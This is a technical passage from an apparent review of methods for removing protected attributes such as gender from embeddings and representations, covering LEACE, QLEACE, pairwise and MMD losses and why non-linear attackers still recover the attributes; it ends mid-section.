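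The formula does not explain why these NMF embeddings would have moved so little. The pull on each user grows with the size of the other group, so it should be strongest on LFM-2B, the largest dataset. With LightGCN on the same data, the backfire was nearly complete. The cause may be how the code handles NMF, or its training settings.

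## Why did the neural network attacker fail where the decision trees succeeded?

Both attackers in the recommender experiments are non-linear, so the neural network can represent the rule "close to the centre means woman" just as the decision trees can. Yet after the pairwise removal of 2023, XGBoost identified almost everyone's gender, while the network did no better than guessing. The network probably failed because the removal left embeddings that differed only by tiny amounts. This doesn't affect a tree, but it can stop a regularised network from learning anything.

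### Shrinking is reversible

Suppose three women and three men each have an embedding of one number, with an overall average of 5. Someone then shrinks every embedding toward the average by a factor of 1,000:

x′ = 5 + (x − 5)/1,000.

| Person | Before | After | Standardised, before or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 4.996 | −1.29 |
| Man | 3 | 4.998 | −0.64 |
| Woman | 4 | 4.999 | −0.32 |
| Woman | 5 | 5.000 | 0 |
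| Woman | 6 | 5.001 | 0.32 |
| Man | 11 | 5.006 | 1.93 |

An attacker who knows the formula can undo the shrinking by multiplying each distance from 5 by 1,000. An attacker who doesn't know the formula can standardise the data by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This gives the same six values whether or not the embeddings were shrunk.

Shrinking the representation doesn't change its mutual information with the attribute either. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a representation can increase this information. If shrinking reduced it, undoing the shrinking would have to increase it, which is impossible. Here it is one bit both before and after, because the women always lie between the second and third man.

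### Why scale doesn't matter to a tree

To build a tree, XGBoost sorts users by each number in their embeddings and tries thresholds between neighbouring values. The score of a threshold depends on which users fall on each side, not on how far they are from it. In the example, two cuts at 3.5 and 8.5 separate the women from the men. After shrinking, cuts at 4.9985 and 5.0035 do the same. XGBoost also applies a regularisation penalty by default, but to the outputs of the tree's leaves, which don't depend on the scale of the inputs.

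The only limit is numerical precision, because users who differ by less than the rounding error can end up with the same value.

Uniform shrinking would have left XGBoost's average accuracy at 67%. Its accuracy rose to 99%, so the removal must also have changed the groups relative to each other, for example by shrinking some more than others.

### Why scale matters to a regularised network

A network multiplies its inputs by weights, so it needs larger weights to get the same output from smaller inputs. Li and colleagues used the network from scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. The library's manual, *Neural network models (supervised)*, warns that the network is sensitive to the scale of its inputs and strongly recommends rescaling them. The attacker settings Li and colleagues list for 2023 don't mention rescaling.

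They do include an L2 regularisation weight of 1.0, which penalises large weights. With that weight written as ρ, the library minimises

average cross-entropy + (ρ/2n) ‖W‖²,

where n is the number of training examples and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights. The manual suggests trying values of ρ from 0.1 down to 0.000001, and the default is 0.0001. A weight of 1.0 is not always too strong, since a demonstration by scikit-learn uses values from 0.1 to 10, but it standardises the inputs first.

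A copy of the library's source code hosted by Gemfury matches the formula and shows that the penalty excludes the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum. A network whose weights are all zero can therefore use a bias to give everyone the same prediction without incurring any penalty.

If the removal leaves women and men very close together, the network can predict gender with confidence only if its output changes steeply with its input. Suppose that every woman ends up 0.001 below the centre and every man 0.001 above it. To give each person's true gender a probability of 73%, the network has to output a score of −1 for the women and +1 for the men, so its output must rise by 1,000 for each unit of input.

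A single hidden unit with input weight u and output weight v gives a slope of at most uv. Since u² + v² is never less than 2uv, a slope of 1,000 requires squared weights that add up to at least 2,000. Spreading the work over more hidden units doesn't lower this total, because each unit can contribute no more than half the sum of its own squared weights. With 94 training users, which is 10% of MovieLens 100K, the penalty is at least

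2,000 / (2 × 94) = 10.6.

In return, the cross-entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.31. Even a perfect classifier could lower it by only 0.69.

A smaller slope doesn't help. If the groups are the same size, a network with slope s can lower the cross-entropy by at most sr/2, where r is the users' average distance from the centre. The penalty is at least ρs/n. Giving everyone the same prediction is therefore optimal whenever

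r < 2ρ/n.

With ρ = 1 and 94 users, this holds for any average distance below 0.021.

More training users would weaken the penalty, but not by enough to change the result at 0.001. If the attackers trained on 80% of users, as in Chen and colleagues' work, that would be 754 users in MovieLens 100K, and the penalty in the example would still be 1.3. In practice it would be 5.0, because the library divides by the batch size, which is at most 200 users by default. The threshold for r would then be 0.01. The same threshold applies if the 2023 attackers trained on about 436 users, as the apparent test set of 110 suggests.

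When an attacker makes the same prediction for every user, a slight imbalance in the training sample is enough to determine which class it puts them all in. This happened in 2023 in five of the six pairwise cases. Recall, the share of one gender that an attacker labels correctly, was below 0.2% in three of them and above 99% in the other two. In the sixth case, NMF on LFM-2B, recall was 17% and accuracy was still only 52%.

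### When the penalty is not decisive

The network did better in Li and colleagues' reproduction. After the pairwise removal, its AUCs were 0.50 and 0.56 on MovieLens 100K and 0.65 to 0.73 on the two larger datasets. Recall on the larger datasets was 62% to 70%, so the network was no longer putting everyone in one class. Either the embeddings stayed further apart than the threshold or the penalty was weaker. Li and colleagues report neither the size of the embeddings nor the network's L2 weight.

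Small inputs would handicap the network even without a penalty. Each hidden unit outputs zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. The network can produce a curved boundary only if some of these bends fall among the users. With scikit-learn's default starting weights and all users within about 0.001 of the centre, a given hidden unit has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of bending there. Most networks with the default 100 units would have no such bend, so they would start as linear classifiers for these users. Training could move the bends, but the gradients for the first layer's weights shrink with the inputs.

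The formulas for unequal contraction predict that a network limited to linear rules would reach an AUC on MovieLens 1M of about 0.64 with NMF and 0.63 with LightGCN. The reported values are 0.65 and 0.73. The NMF result fits the prediction well, but the LightGCN result suggests that the network had learned more than a linear rule or that the removal had stopped before reaching its minimum.

### Was XGBoost over-fitting?

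A real difference between the groups must have remained, because XGBoost succeeded on new users. Over-fitting, which Li and colleagues give as the reason for the contrast between the two attackers, can't explain that success. If the groups had been indistinguishable, XGBoost would have had about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of getting at least 109 of the 110 test users right.

Over-fitting probably doesn't explain such a score. It could if the test users had accidentally been in the training set, but XGBoost could then have memorised the original embeddings too, and its accuracy on those was only 64% to 73%.

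Li and colleagues are right that narrow distributions are hard for their network and easy for XGBoost. But XGBoost's advantage comes from the way trees choose thresholds, and it would exist even if XGBoost never over-fitted.

### How to test the explanation

The explanation for the network's failure is inferred from the published settings. Li and colleagues did not measure how far apart the embeddings were after the removal or try the network on rescaled inputs.

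To test whether scale caused the failure, one could standardise the embeddings after the pairwise removal, using the training users' averages and standard deviations, and then retrain the network. If scale was the cause, the network's AUC should rise toward XGBoost's, though it might not match it, since learning a curved boundary in 16 dimensions from a few hundred users is hard. If the AUC stayed near 0.5, the scale explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

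A second experiment could test scale without any removal by shrinking the original embeddings toward their mean by a factor of 1,000 and running both attackers again. The network should fall to chance while XGBoost's results stay the same. Both tests need only small changes to the published code.

### Usable information

Mutual information can't describe the difference between the two attackers, because it assumes an attacker who can compute anything. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for attackers with limits. Let V be a family of classifiers that output probabilities. The usable information about z in h is

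I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h),

where H_V(z | h) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of V can achieve using h, and H_V(z) is the lowest it can achieve without h. The family must include classifiers that ignore h, so the result is never negative. This is the measure behind the scale that Ravfogel and colleagues used to compare linear guardedness with full independence.

In the six-person example, the mutual information is one bit before and after shrinking, and so is the information that trees with two cuts can use. The information that networks with one hidden layer and squared weights adding up to at most 100 can use falls from more than 0.999 bits to at most 0.08. Standardising the data raises it again.

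Xu and colleagues illustrate such an increase with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a program that reads ordinary language can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about feature extraction, which can make information easier to use without creating any. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that the amount of information a learner can use depends on both the learner and the representation.

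Akbari and colleagues found a case of this while testing their own removal method, which they first tried with a single deep encoder. Neural network attackers did no better than chance at recovering the removed attribute, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which classifies people by their similarity to training examples, was right about 80% of the time. When Akbari and colleagues used a further transformation to reduce the representation's number of dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The original representation had therefore still contained information about the attribute, and they blame the networks' earlier failure mainly on the difficulty of training them.

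The choice of classifier family matters in adversarial training too. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide an attribute from one family of classifiers and then attacked them with others. They used census records, German credit records and health records, with gender, age or both as the attribute. The families were two neural networks of different depths and a weighted vote of the training examples, in which nearby examples count more. An attacker usually did worst against representations trained to resist its own family. In one representation trained to resist the weighted vote, the groups looked evenly mixed when plotted, but a two-layer network still predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.857.

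## Can removing an attribute add information about it?

Removal can add information about an attribute if the change to each person's embedding depends on that person's value of the attribute. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and each embedding is a single number, −1 for half of each group and +1 for the other half, so no attacker can do better than guess. Someone then tries to hide the attribute by halving every number in group 1. The embeddings in that group are now −0.5 or +0.5, so the rule "within 0.75 of zero means group 1" is always right. The mutual information between the embedding and the attribute has risen from zero to one bit, whereas halving the numbers in both groups would have left it at zero.

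### The data-processing inequality

Let h′ be the representation after the removal. If the removal computes h′ from h alone, perhaps with some random noise unrelated to z, then

I(h′; z) ≤ I(h; z).

By the data-processing inequality, h′ cannot contain more information about z than h does. The same limit applies to accuracy. An attacker with h can apply the removal and then classify the result, so the best attacker on h does at least as well as the best attacker on h′.

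That argument fails when the removal also uses z, because an attacker who has only h can't carry out the removal. The general formula is

I(h′; z) = I(h; z) + I(h′; z | h) − I(h; z | h′).

The middle term on the right is the information about z that the removal added, meaning what h′ reveals about z to someone who already knows h. The last term is the information that the removal destroyed, which is what h reveals about z to someone who already knows h′. If the removal takes only h as input, the added term is zero. If it also takes z, the added term can be as large as H(z | h), the uncertainty about z that remains once h is known. In the halving example, h revealed nothing about z, and the removal added one bit and destroyed none.

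A removal is label-free if it applies the same transformation to everyone, and label-dependent if the transformation uses each person's own z. Designing a label-free removal may still require labels. *LEACE*, for example, uses labelled people to fit a formula that makes the group means equal, but can then apply that formula to people whose attribute is unknown.

A limited attacker can still predict the attribute better after a removal that doesn't use the attribute's labels, because usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, does not obey the data processing inequality.

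### When subtracting the group mean leaks

Even a very gentle label-dependent edit can add information. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post by the research group behind LEACE, derives the smallest edit that makes the group means equal when everyone's z is known. For two groups it is

h′ = h + (P(z = 1) − z) δ,

where δ is the mean of group 1 minus the mean of group 0. If the groups are the same size, everyone moves by half of δ, in opposite directions for the two groups. When the groups' distributions have the same shape and differ only in position, this makes them coincide and removes all the information. Otherwise it can do the opposite.

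Suppose the representation is the answer to a yes-or-no question, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and 40% of women and 50% of men say yes. If there are equal numbers of women and men, the edit adds 0.05 to every woman's answer and subtracts 0.05 from every man's.

| | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Men | −0.05 | 0.95 |

Both groups now average 0.45, so linear guardedness holds. But no woman shares a value with any man, and a decision tree with three cuts can identify everyone's gender correctly. Before the edit, no classifier could do so with more than 55% accuracy.

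EleutherAI warns of this danger in the post. In preliminary experiments, for which the post gives no figures, deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the attribute better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI recommends ordinary LEACE when networks will be trained on the edited data. It suggests using the label-dependent version only to study models that are already trained and frozen, since these models can't adapt to the traces this version leaves.

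Medical researchers have long used the formula above, apart from a constant, under the name confound regression. They predict each feature from an unwanted variable, such as age, and keep only the difference between the feature and the prediction. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the removed variable is also the classifier's target. Their first example used a bank's records to predict which customers would take out a term deposit. A decision tree with at most two levels had an AUC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after the removal, although the median correlation between the original and edited features was 0.99.

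Such a rise could mean either that the removal uncovered an existing pattern or that it wrote the answer into the features. To find out which, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the customers, which destroyed any real connection with the answer, and repeated the experiment. The AUC was 0.48 before the removal and 0.99 after it. The shuffled features had no pattern to uncover, so the information must have come from the removal.

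The decision tree had not been trained on the test customers, and Hamdan and colleagues had followed good practice by fitting the removal formula only on the training customers. But applying the formula to a test customer required that customer's own answer, so the leak reached the test set too.

Across ten benchmark datasets, prediction improved after the removal on eight for decision trees, on seven for random forests and neural networks, and on five for support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. Linear models got worse, as expected. On two yes-or-no features from a heart disease dataset, a decision tree needed 117 nodes to reach an AUC of 0.74. After the removal, a tree needed only five nodes to reach 0.99.

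Features with few possible values leak in the way the table shows, and skewed features can leak too. When Hamdan and colleagues generated 100 skewed features at random and removed an unrelated target from them, a random forest could then explain 23% of the target's variance, compared with none when the 100 features were Gaussian.

A weaker version of the problem can arise when the removed variable is only correlated with what the classifier predicts. Hamdan and colleagues used 6,016 speech features from recordings of 126 people to diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Removing a depression score from the features raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.91, and the AUC still reached 0.84 when the features were shuffled. The improved classifier was probably detecting depression, though a clinic might have welcomed it. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports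 a similar but small improvement after removing sex, age and education, and attributes it to the same leak.

### Equal means and equal covariances

Subtracting each class's mean still leaves differences in spread between classes, which can also be removed. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, derived QLEACE, a method that gives every class the same mean and the same covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the representation varies and how the numbers vary together. They prove that no quadratic classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, can then predict the class better than a constant guess. Like linear guardedness, this guarantee covers only convex losses.

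QLEACE moves each class with its own map,

x′ = A(x − m) + m̄,

where m is the class's old mean, m̄ is the mean that all classes will share, and the matrix A stretches or squeezes the class to give it the shared covariance. Optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost, supplies the matrix and the shared covariance that change the data least. With one number per person, A is the average of the classes' standard deviations, weighted by class size, divided by the class's own. In the halving example, if the groups are the same size, the map would put both at −0.75 and +0.75 and hide the attribute again.

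It worked there because the groups differed only in scale. In general, applying a different map to each class leaves information about the class in the output. Suppose the brightness of a pixel runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5 in two equally common classes, but its standard deviation is 0.2 in class A and 0.3 in class B. QLEACE brings both standard deviations to 0.25 by multiplying distances from the mean by 1.25 in class A and 0.83 in class B. A black pixel, with brightness 0, then becomes −0.125 in class A and 0.083 in class B. The means and standard deviations now match, but any value below 0.083 must come from class A.

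A whole image has thousands of such numbers, and its possible values fill a high-dimensional box. Quirke and Belrose point out that each class's map turns this box into a slanted box (a parallelepiped) of a different shape. A sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise the shapes. Digital images also allow only 256 brightness levels per colour, so each map produces its own set of possible values, much as in the yes-or-no example.

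To see whether networks learn this, Quirke and Belrose trained them to classify edited images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as ships. They measured difficulty by description length, the area under a curve that plots the network's error on validation images (its cross-entropy) against the number of training images. A lower value means the network learned the classes more easily. The table gives the results after they rescaled every pixel to zero mean and unit variance. The networks are a plain feedforward network, an early convolutional network (LeNet), and two modern image classifiers (ConvNeXt and Swin).

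| Network | Original images | LEACE | Label-free quadratic | Gradient-based quadratic | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE made the classes harder for the feedforward network to learn than any other method did, but it made them far easier for ConvNeXt to learn than they were from the original images. The difference between 5.09 and 1.67 is much too large to be chance, given uncertainties of about 0.1 and 0.2.

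The modern networks did not pick up the traces immediately. Early in training, QLEACE slowed them more than any other method, and it would have looked like the strongest removal if training had stopped after ten passes through the data. After about 16 passes, the loss fell abruptly and ended lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring". The delay is plausible if networks learn simple statistics before complicated ones, which is the idea their paper set out to examine.

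Swin also backfired, although its description length rose from 8.18 to 9.08. Its final loss was lower than on the original images, but its loss had been high for so long that the total still increased. Older kinds of network can backfire too. On CIFARNet, another image collection, every feedforward network with two or three layers did.

These experiments used classes of objects in photographs, not protected attributes of people, and the networks received edited images instead of embeddings. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the labels mean, but the size of the effect could be quite different for a recommender that represents each user with 16 numbers.

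### Two variants of quadratic removal

The label-free variant applies one transformation to every image. It starts with LEACE and then deletes the directions in which the classes' variances and correlations differ most. By the data-processing inequality, this transformation can't add information about the class, but it leaves some of the differences in covariance in place.

ConvNeXt nevertheless learned slightly more easily after this removal than before, at 4.92 compared with 5.09. The class information can't have increased, so the remaining information must have been easier for the network to use. Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting high-variance directions acts like partial normalisation of the data, which often helps training. They tested this by normalising the images first, but the results were ambiguous.

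The gradient-based variant edits the images directly. It minimises the distances from each class's mean and covariance to the overall mean and covariance, plus a penalty for moving images far from their originals. This is the same kind of objective as the one for editing user embeddings, and it also depends on the labels, because an image's class determines which way it moves.

The paper contradicts itself about this variant. The results section reports that it made learning harder for every network and never backfired, and the table shows the same. But the conclusion urges caution because of backfiring "in all of our quadratic concept erasure methods". The results are the better guide to what happened in these experiments. The conclusion might include the label-free method because ConvNeXt improved slightly after that removal, but the table shows nothing comparable for the gradient-based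 method.

According to the abstract, both variants also avoid injecting information. This is mathematically certain for the label-free variant, but for the gradient-based variant it has only been observed with the networks that Quirke and Belrose tried. A different network might still detect some injected information.

### Edited user embeddings

Li and colleagues' recommender experiments used label-dependent removal. The removal had edited the representations of both training and test users according to each user's gender, although the attackers trained only on the training users. A rule for predicting gender that XGBoost learned from the training users therefore also worked on the test users.

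The rise in XGBoost's accuracy from 67% to 99% does not by itself prove that the pairwise loss added information. With equal groups, 67% accuracy implies that the embeddings contain at least 0.09 bits about gender, and 99% accuracy implies at least 0.92 bits. Both figures are minimums, so the original embeddings could have held more information than XGBoost used. Added information is still the more likely explanation, because the formulas for unequal contraction show that the removal creates a difference in spread between groups whose spread was initially equal.

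Shuffling could also settle the question here. The test would assign the users' genders at random, run the pairwise removal with these false genders, and train XGBoost to predict them. Before the removal, the AUC should be about 0.5, because random labels are unrelated to the users' taste in films. Any success in predicting them afterwards would have to come from the removal, and the contraction formulas imply an AUC close to 1. The published code of Li and colleagues reads the genders from a single file, so the experiment would need little more than a shuffled copy of that file. A failure to predict the random genders would be less conclusive, because Hamdan and colleagues found a simulated case in which shuffling hid a real leak that depended on how the feature and the removed variable occurred together.

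Adversarial training of a recommender is also label-dependent when the embeddings are a lookup table. Training adjusts each user's 16 numbers directly, and the adversary's term in that update, λ(p − z)w, contains the user's own z. The table can therefore encode information about gender that isn't in the ratings. This may have contributed to the reproduction's result on the smallest film dataset, where the network predicted gender better after adversarial training than without it, but the experiment can't rule out an unlucky training run.

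### Encoders that do not see the attribute

By contrast, when an encoder computes a new person's representation from a tweet or a photograph, the representation can't contain more information about z than the input does. Adversarial training uses people's attributes to set the encoder's weights, but once the weights are fixed, the encoder receives only the input.

A representation can contain as much information about the attribute as the input does, which may be more than an unprotected encoder would have kept. Adversarial training changes how the encoder processes the input, so the new representation could include traces of the attribute that the old one left out, or make the same traces easier to detect. Either effect might explain why Song and Shmatikov's attackers sometimes became more accurate as the adversary's weight increased. If the encoder also receives the attribute z, as Xie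 and colleagues' does, the representation can contain even more information about z than the input does.

The guarantee also applies only to people who were not in the encoder's training data. A large encoder could memorise the attribute of everyone in that data and encode it in their representations. An attacker trained on half of those people would then be able to predict the attribute for the other half. The encoder could not do this for people it had never seen.

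Even when a label-free removal can't add information about an attribute, it may leave most of it in place. He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four encoders and averaged the results over 85 pairs of attributes. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5. On new photographs, linear attackers reached 0.54 to 0.55, while neural network attackers reached 0.86 to 0.90. LEACE applies the same transformation to every embedding, so the networks were using information already in the original embeddings.

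### Why matching whole distributions is safe

A label-dependent edit is harmless if the groups' distributions end up identical, because the mutual information between h′ and z is then zero, no matter how much the edit used z. In the formula above, the removal has then destroyed all the information about z that h carried and all that the edit added. Quirke and Belrose note that transporting every class exactly onto one common distribution would defeat any kind of attacker. QLEACE does not achieve this because it matches only means and covariances.

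When each person has one number and the two groups are the same size, it is easy to match the groups exactly. One way is to rank the women and the men separately, then give the woman and the man at each rank the same value, such as the average of their two numbers. The edit uses everyone's gender, but the resulting values contain no information about it.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) gives an example in which such matching also preserves the task. Each person has two numbers. Group 0 forms clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The task label is 1 when the two numbers have the same sign. The encoder leaves group 0 unchanged and reverses both signs for group 1, which puts its clusters exactly on top of group 0's. No attacker can then tell the groups apart, but the sign of the first number still predicts the task label almost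 perfectly.

For real data, they train a separate encoder for each group and bring the two output distributions as close together as they can. Both encoders are invertible, which makes it possible to compute how likely each output is in either group. From this they estimate Δ, which is half the H-divergence between the groups when H includes every possible classifier. If the groups are equally common, no attacker's accuracy can exceed

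(1 + Δ)/2.

With Δ = 0.02, for example, even an ideal attacker would be right only 51% of the time. This limit accounts for any mark the two encoders may have left, because such a mark would increase Δ. A low MMD does not guarantee a similar limit on the attacker's accuracy.

The bound's accuracy depends on the estimates of the groups' original distributions, which are used to calculate Δ. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the truth in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), the true Δ can exceed the calculated value by up to ε. Balunović and colleagues say that computing ε is often infeasible. On census data, their calculated limit was 61.1%, and the attacker they trained reached 59.6%. This result is consistent with the bound, but a stronger attacker could still exceed the limit if the estimates are wrong.

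## Which removal objectives avoid the collapse, and what do they cost?

The pairwise loss rewards every reduction in the distance between a woman's embedding and a man's, including reductions that do nothing to hide gender. A removal method can avoid the collapse this causes if its loss stops drawing embeddings together once the groups look alike, or if a penalty or constraint discourages shrinking. On one widely used set of biographies, these methods lower accuracy on the main task by between 2 and 29 percentage points, and the one with the smallest drop does not stop non-linear attackers.

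### Why matching distributions leaves room for spread

Let X be the embedding of a random woman and Y that of a random man. The average term in the pairwise loss is

E‖X − Y‖² = V_X + V_Y + ‖m_X − m_Y‖²,

where m is a group's mean and V is the average squared distance of its members from that mean. Only the last part measures a difference between the groups, but the loss pushes V_X and V_Y toward zero as well.

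The distribution loss, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²), also includes pairs from the same group. Minimising it makes women's representations more similar to men's and less similar to other women's. Suppose half of each group is at −1 and half at +1. The men at −1 pull a woman at +1 downward, but the women at −1 push her upward with equal force, so she stays where she is. The pairwise loss includes only the pull from the men, so it moves her toward zero.

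The distribution loss therefore doesn't require a collapse, but it still allows one, because MMD is also zero if every user has the same embedding.

### What a wide kernel misses

The distribution loss can also overlook the unequal needles that the pairwise loss produces. If all distances are much smaller than the kernel width σ, the Gaussian kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ². Substituting this into the formula for MMD² makes the spreads cancel and leaves

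MMD² ≈ ‖m_X − m_Y‖² / σ².

For very tight embeddings, the loss measures little more than the difference between the groups' means. If the means are equal and each user's embedding is a single number, the largest remaining term is ¾(V_X − V_Y)²/σ⁴, which is tiny when both variances are much smaller than σ².

The table shows two cases with equal numbers of women and men, each group split evenly between two positions. A decision tree can separate the groups perfectly in both cases. In the last column, σ² is the average squared distance between users.

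| Women | Men | MMD² with σ = 1 | MMD² with σ set from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | −2.5 and +2.5 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| −0.01 and +0.01 | −0.025 and +0.025 | 0.0000002 | 0.18 |

With a fixed σ, shrinking all the embeddings by a factor of 100 reduces the loss to almost zero, although gender is as easy to recover as before. Recomputing σ as the embeddings change stops shrinking from lowering the loss. Otherwise, the penalty for changing the embeddings has to prevent the shrinking.

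Chen and colleagues removed age from a recommender trained on MovieLens 1M, using the distribution loss with two different penalties and with none. The attacker performed at chance each time, but the recommendations became much worse without a penalty. They did not report the spread of the embeddings, so the damage could have come from a collapse or from some other change.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report the σ they used. Most tree-based attackers scored near chance after the distribution loss was applied. Because σ is unknown, those scores are better evidence that no large difference in spread remained than a low loss is.

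### Penalising changed recommendations

Li and colleagues had penalised the distance that embeddings moved, which predicts changes in the recommendations poorly. Chen and colleagues instead penalised changes in each user's original top 20. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the items in their original order, s is an item's new score and n₁, n₂ and so on are random items from outside the list, the penalty for one user is

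Σ max(0, s(vⱼ₊₁) − s(vⱼ) + margin) + Σ max(0, s(nⱼ) − s(vⱼ) + margin).

The first sum grows when neighbouring items swap places or their scores come too close, and the second grows when an item outside the list comes close to entering it. Computing the penalty requires the original model but none of its training data. In the random-noise test described earlier, the penalty's correlation with the similarity of the recommendations was −0.77, compared with −0.26 for the older penalty.

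This penalty also resists collapse. If all users had the same embedding, they would all get the same list, and most of them would incur a penalty because their original lists were different.

The team also extended the method to attributes with many values by comparing each group with an "anchor", the distribution of all users together. For eight countries, this takes eight distances, while comparing every pair of groups would take 28. In terms of average kernel features, the anchor is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the groups, weighted by group size.

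They tested this on the film and music datasets and on records from a short-video app, using embeddings of 32 numbers. The main attacker was a neural network trained on 80% of the users. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies across groups, fell from 43% to 12.5% when predicting a music listener's country, which is the same as guessing among eight countries. On the video data, it fell from 82% to 56% for an attribute with two values, where guessing would give 50%, so some leakage remained.

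On average, the removal reduced NDCG, the measure of recommendation quality, by 1.9%. The same distribution loss with the older penalty reduced it by 4.9%, and adversarial training by 6.3%.

### Several attributes at once

Removing gender and then age can bring some of the gender information back, because the second edit changes the embeddings again. *LEGO*, by Yu and colleagues, edits the original embeddings separately for each attribute, producing one copy without gender, another without age, and so on. It then takes a weighted average of the copies and adjusts only the weights.

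Both steps minimise an estimate of mutual information. A neural network q learns to predict the attribute z from the embedding h, and the estimate is

E log q(z | h) − E log q(z̃ | h),

where z̃ is the attribute of a randomly chosen user. It is large if the network gives users' own attributes much higher probabilities than other people's. The estimate is an upper bound on the mutual information only if the network is accurate enough. Like an adversary, a weak network can therefore miss information that a stronger attacker would find.

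A hard limit on how far the embedding table can move protects the recommendations. If a step takes the table further than ε from the original, the method moves it back to that distance. Moving every embedding to the mean would change the table by the square root of the summed squared distances from the mean, so any smaller ε prevents a complete collapse.

Yu and colleagues compared LEGO with Chen and colleagues' method applied to one attribute after another. Averaged over their experiments, LEGO reduced attackers' balanced accuracy by 24% and recommendation quality (NDCG) by 3.4%, compared with 21% and 5.6% for the older method. But LEGO's protection varied by dataset. For gender and age together, attackers scored 36% to 47% on MovieLens 100K and 51% to 56% on MovieLens 1M. Guessing gives about 40% to 42%, depending on how one averages the two attributes.

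Averaging may explain some of this leakage, since the copy without age can still contain gender. Yu and colleagues bound how much worse their two-step result can be than the best joint removal, but they don't prove that little information remains. Their proof also assumes that a small change in the embeddings changes the mutual information only slightly, which is not generally true of edits that depend on the attribute. In the earlier yes-or-no example, even a tiny shift in opposite directions for women and men would have revealed everyone's gender.

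### Equal means in closed form

LEACE takes neither a trained adversary nor gradient descent. Its formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − m),

where m is the mean of all the representations. The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that are then correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two groups, this simplifies to

h′ = h − δ × (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

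where δ is the difference between the group means and Σ is the covariance matrix of h. Everyone moves along δ, by an amount that depends on h alone. Averaging the formula over each group shows that the difference between the means becomes exactly zero.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The groups differ only in the mean of the first number. Setting that number to 0 would equalise the group means, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces it with half of the second number, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second, and this reduces the average squared change to 0.75.

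A representation is linearly guarded when no linear predictor can use it to predict the protected attribute better than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves that its formula achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the representation of any linear map, with or without a constant shift. The guarantee is exact for the data used to fit the formula and approximate for new people.

LEACE does little damage to the representation because it removes at most k − 1 dimensions when there are k groups. With 18 grammatical categories, such as nouns and verbs, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of null-space projection removed 360 and still left the categories predictable. When LEACE removed gender from the language model BERT's representations of biographies, the accuracy of profession predictions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

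Removing one direction from hundreds cannot collapse the embeddings, but it leaves non-linear traces of the attribute. In He and colleagues' tests, neural networks still predicted the attribute accurately after LEACE was applied. The paper *LEACE* conjectures that stopping every non-linear attacker without damaging the representation is computationally infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and erasing it might be as hard as decrypting it.

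### Linear removal among non-linear features

Linear removal can be extended by computing non-linear features, such as squares and products of the original numbers, and removing the attribute linearly from those. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas et al., 2022) does this with several kernels, each of which defines its own set of features. The method uses an adversarial game to find the direction in feature space that best predicts the attribute, then deletes that direction. A neural network then learns to map each original vector to a new vector in the original space whose features match the cleaned ones.

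They tried to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Before removal, attackers using any of the kernels could tell male-biased words from female-biased ones with more than 99% accuracy. The table shows their average accuracy after removal.

| Kernel used for removal | Attacker with the same kernel and settings | Gaussian attacker with its own settings | Neural network attacker |
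|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 96% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 93% | 97% |

Changing only the settings of the polynomial kernel restored an attacker's accuracy to 98%. Combining several kernels did not help, and a network with one hidden layer always recovered gender.

Akbari and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that linear removal in feature space stops only linear attackers in that space. Another attacker can compute other functions of the same features, just as a neural network can find non-linear traces after LEACE. The kernel method reduced the accuracy of profession predictions only from 76.9% to 74.2%, but we can infer little from this about how much accuracy would be lost by protecting against attackers in general.

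### A projection that matches the distributions

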